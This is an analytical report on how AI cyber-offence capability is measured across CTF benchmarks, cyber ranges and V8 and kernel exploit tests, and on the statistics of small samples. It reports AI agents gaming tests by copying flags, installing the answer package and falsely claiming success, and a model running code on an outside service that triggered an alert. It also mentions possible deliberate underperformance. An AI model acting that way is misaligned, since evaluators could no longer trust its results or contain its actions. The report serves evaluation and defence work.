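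Zero Energy has no time horizon, but the same arithmetic gives a rough check. If steps are independent and equally hard, the logarithm of the full success rate is proportional to the number of steps, so that number cancels out when we compare two models on the same range. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was probably below 22% and GPT-6 Astra's above 76%. Dividing the logarithms of these limits shows that the risk of failure per step must have fallen at least fivefold, however many steps the range has. The scoring exaggerates the difference between the models, but under these assumptions the improvement is still large.

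### When steps are not independent

The steps of a real attack aren't independent, most obviously because an agent can notice a failure and try again. If each try works 90% of the time and the agent can retry once after a failure, its reliability per step rises to 99%. It then completes 72% of its attacks instead of 3%, although it is no better at any single action. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found the later one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. Recovering from errors is a real ability, so a sudden gain from it is not just an effect of scoring.

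Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model nearly always completes the first 31 steps but completes the last step only 3% of the time, while its successor completes it 52% of the time. Complete attacks rise from 3% to 52%, as in the earlier example. But the average number of completed steps rises only from 31.0 to 31.5, so partial credit would almost hide the change. A record of where each attempt stopped would reveal it, because the older model's failures would be concentrated at the last step instead of spread across the attack.

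A model's reliability at a given step may depend on how long the whole task is. Ord's model predicts that the time horizon at 80% success should be about a third of the horizon at 50%, but METR found it to be only a quarter to a sixth. Ord has since concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data can't establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

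Zhao then ran four experiments on two open models, using a task in which a program could check every step. When the task had twice as many steps, the models were less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. If agents attacking a network behave similarly, multiplying success rates from short tests will overestimate how often they complete a long attack.

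### When the threshold is real

An exploit either gives the attacker control or it does not. In The Last Ones, the goal is to steal data from a protected database, and a model that completes 31 steps has not stolen it. For the victim, a rise from 3% to 52% in complete attacks is a leap, even if the model's reliability improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds of their own, and they don't claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

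Some later studies have found sudden changes that finer scoring does not remove. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues found that abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even on a continuous score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) varied only the random seed used in training. As models grew, some seeds produced steady improvement and others a sudden jump, and the models fell into distinct clusters even on continuous measures. Most of this evidence comes from simple tasks and small or partly retrained models, so it shows that real breaks are possible but not that one happened in 2026.

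A model may also become dangerous before its score rises sharply. A model that completes 3.4% of its attacks would probably score zero in ten attempts, yet an attacker who could make twenty independent attempts unnoticed would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Partial success can matter too, because a skilled person might finish an attack that the model could not.

The full success rate shows how often a model would carry out the whole attack unaided. Partial success is better for judging how quickly ability is growing and how close a model is to its first complete attack. Evaluators should report both, along with the step at which each attempt stopped. AISI already publishes the number of complete attacks and the average number of steps completed for The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, which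 gives a coarser partial score.

### What ten attempts can show

Attempts on a cyber range are expensive, so evaluators usually make only a few. If a model's true success rate is r, ten independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)^10. This is 5% when r is about 26%, so zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). The report's earlier limits for Zero Energy come from the same calculation.

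The most common formula for error bars is the observed success rate, s, plus or minus 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n), where n is the number of attempts. When every attempt fails, this gives an error of zero, even though ten failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that such intervals were usually much too narrow. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for success rates, which gives sensible limits even at 0% and 100%.

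| Successes in 10 attempts | Common formula, 95% interval | Wilson, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

Fisher's exact test compares two models by giving the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if both had the same true success rate. This probability, the p-value, is about 0.21 for 3 successes in 10 against 0 in 10, so chance is a reasonable explanation. For 6 against 0 it is about 0.01. With 10 attempts each, a model needs at least 5 successes against 0 for the p-value to fall below the customary limit of 0.05. AISI's newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The p-value is about 0.37, so these attempts alone can't establish which model is better at this range.

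A high p-value does not show that two models are equal. Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is very conservative with small samples, and prefer to calculate the probability that one model is better. If we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, 3 successes against 0 give a probability of about 95% that the more successful model is better. But it might be only slightly better, so this is weak evidence of a jump.

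Ten attempts can also easily miss a large gain. If one model truly succeeds 3% of the time and its successor 52%, Fisher's test on ten attempts each will give a p-value below 0.05 only a little over half the time. Evaluators can use this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to decide how many attempts to run. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends it for choosing the number of test questions. This is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US. It also recommends running each question several times and reporting the uncertainty in the results. The guide leaves tests of agents, such as cyber ranges, to other documents, but notes that many of the same practices apply.

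Very low success rates are harder to measure. The weakest model in the table of generations would need more than a thousand attempts, on average, to complete one attack. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that can measure such low rates and use small models to predict the success of larger ones. PassUntil samples answers until one passes, which is practical for short answers but hardly for attacks that use up to 100 million tokens each.

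An approach that takes fewer resources is to predict which tasks a model should be able to solve. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) did this for coding tasks, and its predictions improved when they were based on the surrounding code and the correct solution as well as the problem statement. Similar predictions for attacks could help show whether a model's first successes are surprising.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

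A hundred attempts on The Last Ones would measure a model's success rate on that network very precisely, but would reveal little about how it would do on other networks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a test from accuracy on all similar questions. The second has wider error bars because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on one test without good evidence that they differ on similar tasks in general.

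Repeated runs add little to the broader estimate when they mostly agree with one another. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures. If runs had been independent, with success depending only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% would have been. A standard formula from survey research shows how much information such runs lose:

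effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.7, ten runs of one task give only as much information as about 1.4 separate tasks.

The same problem arises when different tasks have a common source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and measured how much a model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in V8, so its score is weaker evidence about other software than a score from the same number of tasks spread across many programs would be.

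AISI accounts for both kinds of variation in its time horizons by resampling. It draws tasks at random from the original list, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then draws runs for each of those tasks in the same way and recalculates the horizon. AISI did this 1,000 times for each model. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks and run results AISI happened to get.

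Resampling cannot add variety that the original tasks lack. In Qiu's experiments with coding tasks, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time contained it only 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects, and never when they came from one. Qiu instead estimates the variation between sources from other systems' earlier results, which worked well for tests drawn from two or more projects. But this method requires earlier results from many sources, and in May 2026 AISI had only two cyber ranges.

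## What can capture-the-flag tests still show?

CTFs are plentiful, unlike cyber ranges. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) counted 192 online CTF competitions in the first eight months of 2025. Researchers have long used puzzles from such competitions to measure offensive capability, but the best models now solve nearly all the established puzzles, so a new model can be far better than its predecessor and score almost the same.

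### From competition to benchmark

Teams in a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition race to solve puzzles in fields such as web security, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). To make a benchmark, researchers collect old puzzles, package them to run on any computer, and give a model the files that the human players received. A short program compares the model's answer with the flag, a piece of secret text that players find by solving the puzzle. These tests take little work to build and grade because the puzzles already exist and no expert has to read the answers. Competitions also record how quickly people solved each puzzle, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on AI models.

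*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions and rates each by how long the first human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The first team is the fastest of many, so most experts would need longer. In one task, the model has to find and combine two mistakes in a site's files to get past a login page that asks for a one-time code. Many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so the researchers also split each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains a particular flaw, and gave partial credit for the answers.

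Two older collections, InterCode-CTF and NYU CTF Bench, are easier. InterCode-CTF uses high-school-level puzzles, and NYU CTF Bench draws on university-level competitions from 2017 to 2023. AISI's suite has 95 tasks in four tiers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI built the advanced tasks with the security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

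### How the tests filled up

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without hints, none solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. In April 2026, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, leaving out five for technical reasons, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative" about the best models. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-level task in its own suite before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts.

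Anthropic also found that it had marked some correct Cybench answers wrong in earlier tests. It corrected the older models' scores, but anyone who compared Mythos Preview with the originally published scores would have overestimated the gain.

OpenAI changed its internal CTFs over time. In July 2025, it removed trivial puzzles and added recent ones. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 then scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional-level puzzles in April 2026. By July, OpenAI had switched to 63 harder puzzles, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately scored 96.7%. OpenAI retired its internal CTFs in September, eight weeks after it first reported results on the harder set.

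OpenAI had chosen those 63 puzzles because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, even with a lot of computing power. This is a sensible way to make a test harder, but it biases comparisons with GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of that model's failures were bad luck, and it would do a little better on a second try, so its successors' improvement over it looks larger than it is. Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol is fairer, since OpenAI did not select the puzzles based on GPT-5.5's failures.

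### A rise of 49 points in three months

OpenAI's capture-the-flag score rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but other testers found no similar jump between the two models. GPT-5 solved 29 of Irregular's 41 challenges, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26. METR's time horizon for software tasks rose from 2 hours 15 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of the gain to "compaction", which lets the model continue coherently when its working memory fills up. Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, so it may have missed an improvement that OpenAI's tests could detect. METR tried compaction on software tasks and found no significant benefit.

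The scoring probably also made the gain look bigger. OpenAI reported pass@12, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts. If all the puzzles were equally hard, single-attempt success rates of 2.6% and 11.2% would produce scores of 27% and 76%. The puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true single-attempt rates were higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from the pass@12 scores alone.

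Pass@12 also saturates early. A model that solves each puzzle on one attempt in five already scores 93%, which leaves little room to record an improvement.

### The ceiling effect

The closer a score is to 100%, the less a given improvement can raise it. Log-odds make the effect easy to calculate. For a score s,

log-odds = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)).

Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, equal gains in ability on the same test add equal amounts to the log-odds of success. Going from a score of 27% to 76%, a gain of 49 points, raises the log-odds by about 2.15 (from −0.99 to 1.15), which multiplies the odds by about 8.6. For a model that scores 90%, the same improvement would raise the odds from 9:1 to about 77:1, so its score would rise by less than 9 points, to 98.7%.

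| Score before | Score after the same gain | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.1% | 26.1 |
| 27% | 76.0% | 49.0 |
| 50% | 89.5% | 39.5 |
| 76% | 96.4% | 20.4 |
| 90% | 98.7% | 8.7 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 |

The smaller gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a test has 60 puzzles and each model gets one attempt at each. A rise from 27% to 76% means about 30 more puzzles solved, which chance could hardly explain. But a rise from 90% to 98.7% means only about five more, from 54 to 59, and the p-value for that difference is 0.11 under Fisher's exact test.

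Converting scores to log-odds corrects the distortion but can't restore the missing information. Solving 59 puzzles instead of 58 raises the log-odds by 0.71, a third of the gain in the example, and one lucky attempt could account for the difference. Near the ceiling, analysts will tend to miss real jumps if they use percentages and may mistake noise for jumps if they use log-odds.

### Two models that looked alike

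By the spring of 2026, only the expert tier of AISI's suite could still distinguish between the leading models. Several sources have published results from this tier, and their figures sometimes differ. The table gives the average success rate on single attempts.

| Model | AISI or OpenAI, April | The Decoder | OpenAI, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 48.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 52.4% | – |
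| Claude Mythos Preview | 73% | 68.6% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7% | 71.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 95.0% |

The expert tier is small, so the gap between Mythos Preview's two scores, 73% and 68.6%, represents only a few successes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, which correspond to 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. With five attempts at each of 21 tasks, 73% is 77 successes out of 105, and 68.6% is 72. A second round of attempts could easily produce a difference of five successes, and so could a change in how AISI graded a single task. A different checkpoint is a less likely reason, because The Decoder reports the same three successes in ten for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones as AISI's first report, whereas the newer checkpoint succeeded in six.

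GPT-5.5's score moved much further, from 66.7% to 85.0%. The margins of error that OpenAI published in July fit a tier of 20 tasks, so AISI may have dropped one. But dropping one task could have raised 71.4% to 75% at most, so something else probably changed too, such as the scaffold or the version of the model. The choice of figure greatly affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 28 points more than GPT-5.5's original result but only 10 points more than the result OpenAI published alongside Sol's.

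Many readers concluded from the spring results that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos Preview on CTFs and that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Anthropic had estimated that a rival would need six to eighteen months to release a similar model.

The CTF scores were weak evidence for this. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on AISI's second-hardest tier, so even an improvement as large as OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76% would have added less than one point. The expert tier left more room for improvement, but OpenAI gives GPT-5.5's score there a margin of error of about 16 points either way. With a gap of only 2.8 points between the models, either one could be clearly better.

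The models looked alike partly because the tests were saturated and partly because some testers had used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found was actually close to GPT-5.5.

### When full marks are impossible

Some CTF puzzles cannot be solved because of packaging mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 206 puzzles in NYU CTF Bench had faults, such as missing files or a set-up that did not work. If all 26 were unsolvable, a perfect model would score only 87%. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by writing a solution script for every Cybench task and running it automatically to confirm that the task still worked.

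A hidden ceiling makes gains look smaller than they are. Suppose 13% of the puzzles have no solution, so the highest possible score is 87%, and two successive models score 80% and 85%. The raw scores show a gain of 0.35 in log-odds. But the models solved 92% and 97.7% of the solvable puzzles, a gain of 1.31, which is nearly four times as large. Epoch AI allows for such ceilings in its index by treating an estimated maximum score as full marks.

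GPT-5.6 Sol may already have reached the ceiling of AISI's expert tier. OpenAI reports its score as 95.0% ± 9.8%. The usual formula gives that margin if Sol solved 19 of 20 tasks on every attempt and never solved the other one, which could be very hard or broken. At least one of AISI's cyber tests of Sol was impossible, and the model responded by running code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert.

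### Published solutions

Although faulty tasks lower scores, published solutions raise them. CTF players often post explanations of how they solved a puzzle, and a model may have been trained on these. If it can search the web, it can also look them up during the test.

Lee and colleagues added web search to an existing CTF agent, and its score on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them, the agent copied the flag from somewhere else, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. Once, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

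It is harder to tell how much a model remembers from training. When Lee and colleagues told two models to rely only on their own reasoning, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. The agents also did worse on new puzzles in live competitions, solving 6.3% compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, but the live puzzles may have been harder. The models in these experiments, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the best.

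Newer models still sometimes try to cheat. AISI saw GPT-5.6 Sol do so in 12% of its cyber test samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that success counts can't show which flags a model captured legitimately, and that evaluators need to examine the record of each attempt.

Contamination can create a false jump if solutions appear online after one model's training data ends but before its successor's does. This is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's rise from 27% to 76%, because both models could have seen the solutions. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's set as a filtered part of NYU CTF Bench, and most of those puzzles had been public for years before either model came out.

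Live competitions avoid the problem because nobody has published the solutions yet. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest events, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. This is good evidence that its skill did not come from memorised answers. But live competitions are poorly suited to measuring jumps, since the next model will face different puzzles and opponents.

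### What the puzzles leave out

Someone solving a CTF knows that the target has a flaw the designer meant to be exploitable, and the target is small. An attacker searching a large codebase has to decide where to look and may spend days on code that contains nothing useful. According to OpenAI's November 2025 system card, CTFs follow scripted attack paths and do not test whether a model can plan a whole campaign or adapt to an opponent.

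These omissions can make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's CTFs but could not build a complete working exploit against the well-defended real software OpenAI tested it on. According to OpenAI, the model's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CTFs, but experts who tried it on cyber tasks saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

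CTFs can also miss a large improvement in abilities they don't test. Irregular's Atomic Challenges, which resemble CTFs in testing single skills, gave almost no sign that GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's average success rate was 91% in vulnerability research and exploitation and 98% in network attacks, and Astra's was 100% in both. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where models must carry out long attacks, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%.

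Harder puzzles could separate strong models for a while. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026) built ten realistic CTFs on virtual machines and gave partial credit for reaching milestones. The best of the ten commercial models they tested in the spring of 2026 completed 35% of the milestones on average. Models did worst when they had to search in unusual ways or keep adapting over a long task. However, the 63 puzzles that OpenAI chose for their difficulty were saturated in the first results it published.

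### Where they still help

CTFs remain useful for deciding which models need more expensive tests. A low score is more informative than a high one, provided that the evaluators tried hard to get the model's best performance. A model that cannot solve small puzzles with known flaws is unlikely to break into a well-defended network, but solving them all does not show that it could. OpenAI made a similar point in November 2025, when it described excellent results on its CTFs and two other tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for its High risk level.

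Capture-the-flag tests (CTFs) also work well on weaker models, whose scores are still far from the ceiling. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol alongside two smaller models, Terra and Luna. It tested Sol against real software and concluded that the model did not reach Critical, OpenAI's highest risk level. Because Terra and Luna scored lower than Sol on tests such as the internal CTFs, OpenAI extended the conclusion to them without repeating the expensive tests on real software. CTFs are also good for tracking how far open-weight models lag behind, since those models' scores still have room to rise. AISI's easier tiers have results going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2022, a longer record than any of the newer tests has.

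A saturated test is especially good at detecting an unexpected drop. If a model has a 99% chance of solving each of 60 independent puzzles, the chance that it fails six or more is less than 1 in 20,000. Six failures would therefore be a clear warning that something had changed, even though the test could hardly detect an improvement.

GPT-6 Astra's results contain a small drop of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved all 22 of Irregular's Atomic Challenges at least once, but Astra solved 20. Since Astra averaged 100% in the other two categories, both failures must have been in evasion, which tests whether a model can avoid detection. Sol averaged 56% in evasion, so it may have solved those two challenges by luck. Or Astra may have refused to attempt them, run into a technical fault, or held back deliberately. Irregular would have to read the logs of the failed attempts to find out which.

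## Do working exploits and simulated network attacks reveal more?

By the spring of 2026, the best models had solved nearly every CTF, but they still failed most exploit-building tests and rarely completed an attack on a simulated network. The harder tests could therefore measure how far Claude Mythos Preview, and later GPT-6 Astra, had moved ahead. These tests are also closer to an attacker's work, because they use flaws from real software or require an attack across many machines.

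### From a crash to full control

CyberGym has 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The model has to write an input that reproduces a given flaw, and the main sign of success is a crash (Lee and Brumley, 2026, *ExploitBench*). *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early February, Claude's success rate on CyberGym had doubled in four months.

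A crash is easy to check, but it falls far short of a working exploit, and some flaws rarely cause crashes. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, translates web page code into faster machine code, and a mistake in that translation may produce a wrong result without a visible error. Lee and Brumley found that models seldom triggered crashes from such flaws.

ExploitBench records how far a model gets beyond the crash. For each of 41 flaws in V8, the model receives the source code, a short description and the maintainers' fix, which shows where the mistake was. V8's usual defences stay on. The most important is a sandbox, which confines a web page's objects to one region of memory so that a flaw there does not expose the rest of the program. ExploitBench checks for sixteen capabilities, grouped into five tiers. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier at least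 once in three attempts. The last row gives the result for the hardest capability in the top tier.

| What the model has to do | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the code that contains the flaw | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 24 | 27 | 37 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | 12 | 13 | 35 |
| Get beyond the sandbox | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Run code of its own choosing | 0 | 0 | 18 |

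All three models reached the faulty code every time, so this step, which is mostly reading once a model has the repair, no longer separates them. Mythos Preview triggered 13 more flaws than Opus 4.7, but the difference between them was clearest at the sandbox. Opus 4.7 gained some control inside the sandbox on 12 flaws and never escaped. Mythos Preview gained control inside it on 35 flaws, escaped on 21 of them, and ran its own code on 18 of those 21.

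A test that measured only triggering would have scored Opus 4.7 at 59% and Mythos Preview at 90%, without showing that only one of them could get past the sandbox. But the counts exaggerate the contrast between triggering and full control. In log-odds, the gain in triggering is about 1.9. The gain in full control is at least 2.3, assuming Opus 4.7's true rate is 7%, the highest plausible rate given zero successes on 41 flaws. That gain could be much larger, but we can't tell how much from a score of zero.

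### How the graders catch false successes

Models sometimes claim to have succeeded when they haven't, or score highly in ways unrelated to the flaw. Lee and Brumley therefore used programs rather than human or AI judges to check every capability.

ExploitBench checks that a model has triggered the flaw by running its input on both the vulnerable and the repaired version of V8. A crash counts only if the repaired version does not crash, which rules out crashes with other causes. To test control of memory, the grader places a random number in memory, and the model's code must fetch it. The code must succeed three times, with memory rearranged each time, so it cannot rely on a location copied from an earlier run. At the highest level, the code must make the operating system do something that JavaScript cannot request.

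The model can modify and rebuild its own copy of V8 while it works, but the grader uses untouched copies. Lee and Brumley also closed two loopholes in early prototypes that let a model read the grader's secrets from the disk or end the program in a way that looked like a crash. An exploit that works only some of the time gets no credit, although it might be enough for an attacker who can retry.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler check that suits many kinds of program. The model must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. Each environment generates a new flag, so no model can have memorised it. The test includes 520 flaws in ordinary applications and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

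Old software usually has several flaws, and the flag doesn't show which one the model used, so the result also depends on the AI judge. To test how reliable such judges are, two of the researchers classified 58 successful attempts by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their classification every time. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it in 56 cases, and in both of its mistakes it accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw.

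For most models, Wang and colleagues used both judges and had people settle the disagreements. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview itself and used only the Claude judge. Using one judge probably made little difference. If the judge wrongly accepts 2 in every 28 unrelated exploits, as it did in the check, Mythos Preview's corrected total would be about 152 successes instead of 157.

The decision to count only the intended flaw matters far more:

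| Model | Flags retrieved | With the intended flaw | With another flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |

Counting all flags, including those captured through a flaw other than the one given, would shrink Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 from about tenfold to sixfold, but would raise GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4 from about twofold to threefold. Most often, the extra flags came when the model found a more useful flaw near the one it was given. In rarer cases, it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Excluding these flags gives a cleaner test of exploit-building but discards some evidence about finding vulnerabilities.

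### How large were Mythos Preview's gains?

Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws during a project with Mozilla, the browser's maker. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

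Calculating success rates from the figures 2 and 181 requires the number of attempts. According to a description of the test called *Firefox 147*, Anthropic turned the original experiment into a structured evaluation with 50 categories of crash. The version in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview had 250 trials, which would be five per category. If the 181 exploits came from those trials, the success rate was 72%. Opus 4.6's two successes came from the earlier, less formal experiment, a slightly different test on which its success rate was about 1% or lower.

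A gap that wide is not due to chance or small changes in the test, but 250 trials on one program are much weaker evidence than 250 trials on different programs. Several crashes can have the same cause, so one or two easily exploited flaws might account for many of the successes. In addition, the target was the JavaScript engine on its own, not the complete browser.

ExploitGym covers more software and shows a smaller gain, from 15 successes for Opus 4.6 to 157 for Mythos Preview. Part of this gain reflects Opus 4.6's low score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the best of the other models except GPT-5.5, solved 54 tasks despite refusing 36, about a third of Mythos Preview's total. In log-odds, Mythos Preview's gain is 2.5 over Opus 4.6 but only 1.2 over GPT-5.4.

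Opus 4.7 would have been an even worse baseline. It is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved only 7 tasks, because its runs often ended early with the conclusion that a flaw could not be exploited. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.7 would show a 22-fold gain, but some of that gain would come from Opus 4.7 stopping early.

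Giving up does not explain the gap between the same two models on ExploitBench. Even in the variant that urges models to continue, Opus 4.7 got beyond the sandbox on only one flaw and never ran its own code. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws in that variant and 18 in the standard one. Cheng and colleagues combine the two variants and report 21 of 41 flaws. That is a fair measure of the model's best performance, but it uses twice as many attempts as the 18.

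Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts on ExploitGym, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. Nobody has published a run without the file, so its effect is unknown, though the effect would have to be very large to account for a tenfold gain.

Success rates from different tests can't be compared directly, even for one model and one kind of target. Mythos Preview exploited 12 of the 193 kernel flaws in ExploitGym, where it had to attempt every flaw and had two hours for each. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, it picked 40 flaws that looked exploitable from a list of 100 known kernel flaws and built exploits for more than half of those 40, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. One of those exploits took it most of a day.

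### What happens when the defences are on

Wang and colleagues obtained their main results with standard defences switched off. They then repeated the successful attempts with the defences on:

| Model | Successes, defences off | Still successful, defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |

The defences stopped most exploits by every model but widened the gap between the two strongest. Mythos Preview had 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without defences and 2.1 times as many with them. On V8 alone, Mythos Preview had 38 successes to GPT-5.5's 27 without defences, and 17 to 3 with them.

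These results help to settle how close GPT-5.5 was to Mythos Preview, which the saturated CTFs could not do. The two models' scores are far apart on ExploitBench because all its targets are in V8 and all its defences are on. GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code there on only one flaw, and only when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's scaffold. On the Linux kernel, however, GPT-5.5 was stronger, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12, and 8 to 3 with the defences on. Mythos Preview was ahead overall, but testing only V8 flaws makes its lead look larger and more general than it was.

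### Counting stolen money

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside collaborators, scores a model by the dollar value of the funds it steals from smart contracts in a simulation. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. The model isn't told what flaw a contract has, so the test covers both finding the flaw and exploiting it.

Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts whose real-life exploits became public after every model's training cutoff. Each model had eight attempts. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

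That 75% lead is tiny when measured in months of progress. Cheng and colleagues report that the revenue of successive Claude models has recently doubled every 0.7 months, so a 75% gain, or 0.81 doublings, represents about 17 days. Mythos Preview may still have been better than expected, because a model that has exploited every contract has little left to gain. The dollar total is a poor measure of skill, since exploiting one contract that holds a lot of money can raise it more than exploiting several that hold little. The number of contracts exploited would be easier to interpret, although 12 is too few for a precise comparison.

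### A perfect score in under four months

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, and on 3 September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if the model runs its own code in at least one of five attempts, so the score means that Astra did this for all 41 flaws, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Mythos Preview, which had the highest score in May, managed 18, or 21 with both variants combined.

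At least one of the 41 successes was the contamination case described in the first section, in which Astra exploited a different flaw that it had memorized. The grader accepted the result because its final check confirms that the model's code ran but doesn't identify which flaw allowed it to run. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such results.

Mythos Preview had built an exploit that worked almost every time for the flaw that Astra failed to exploit in that attempt. Publicly known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time. Seunghyun Lee, who built the benchmark with Brumley, and someone who had written an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same plan that Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean that Astra was better than Mythos Preview at every task.

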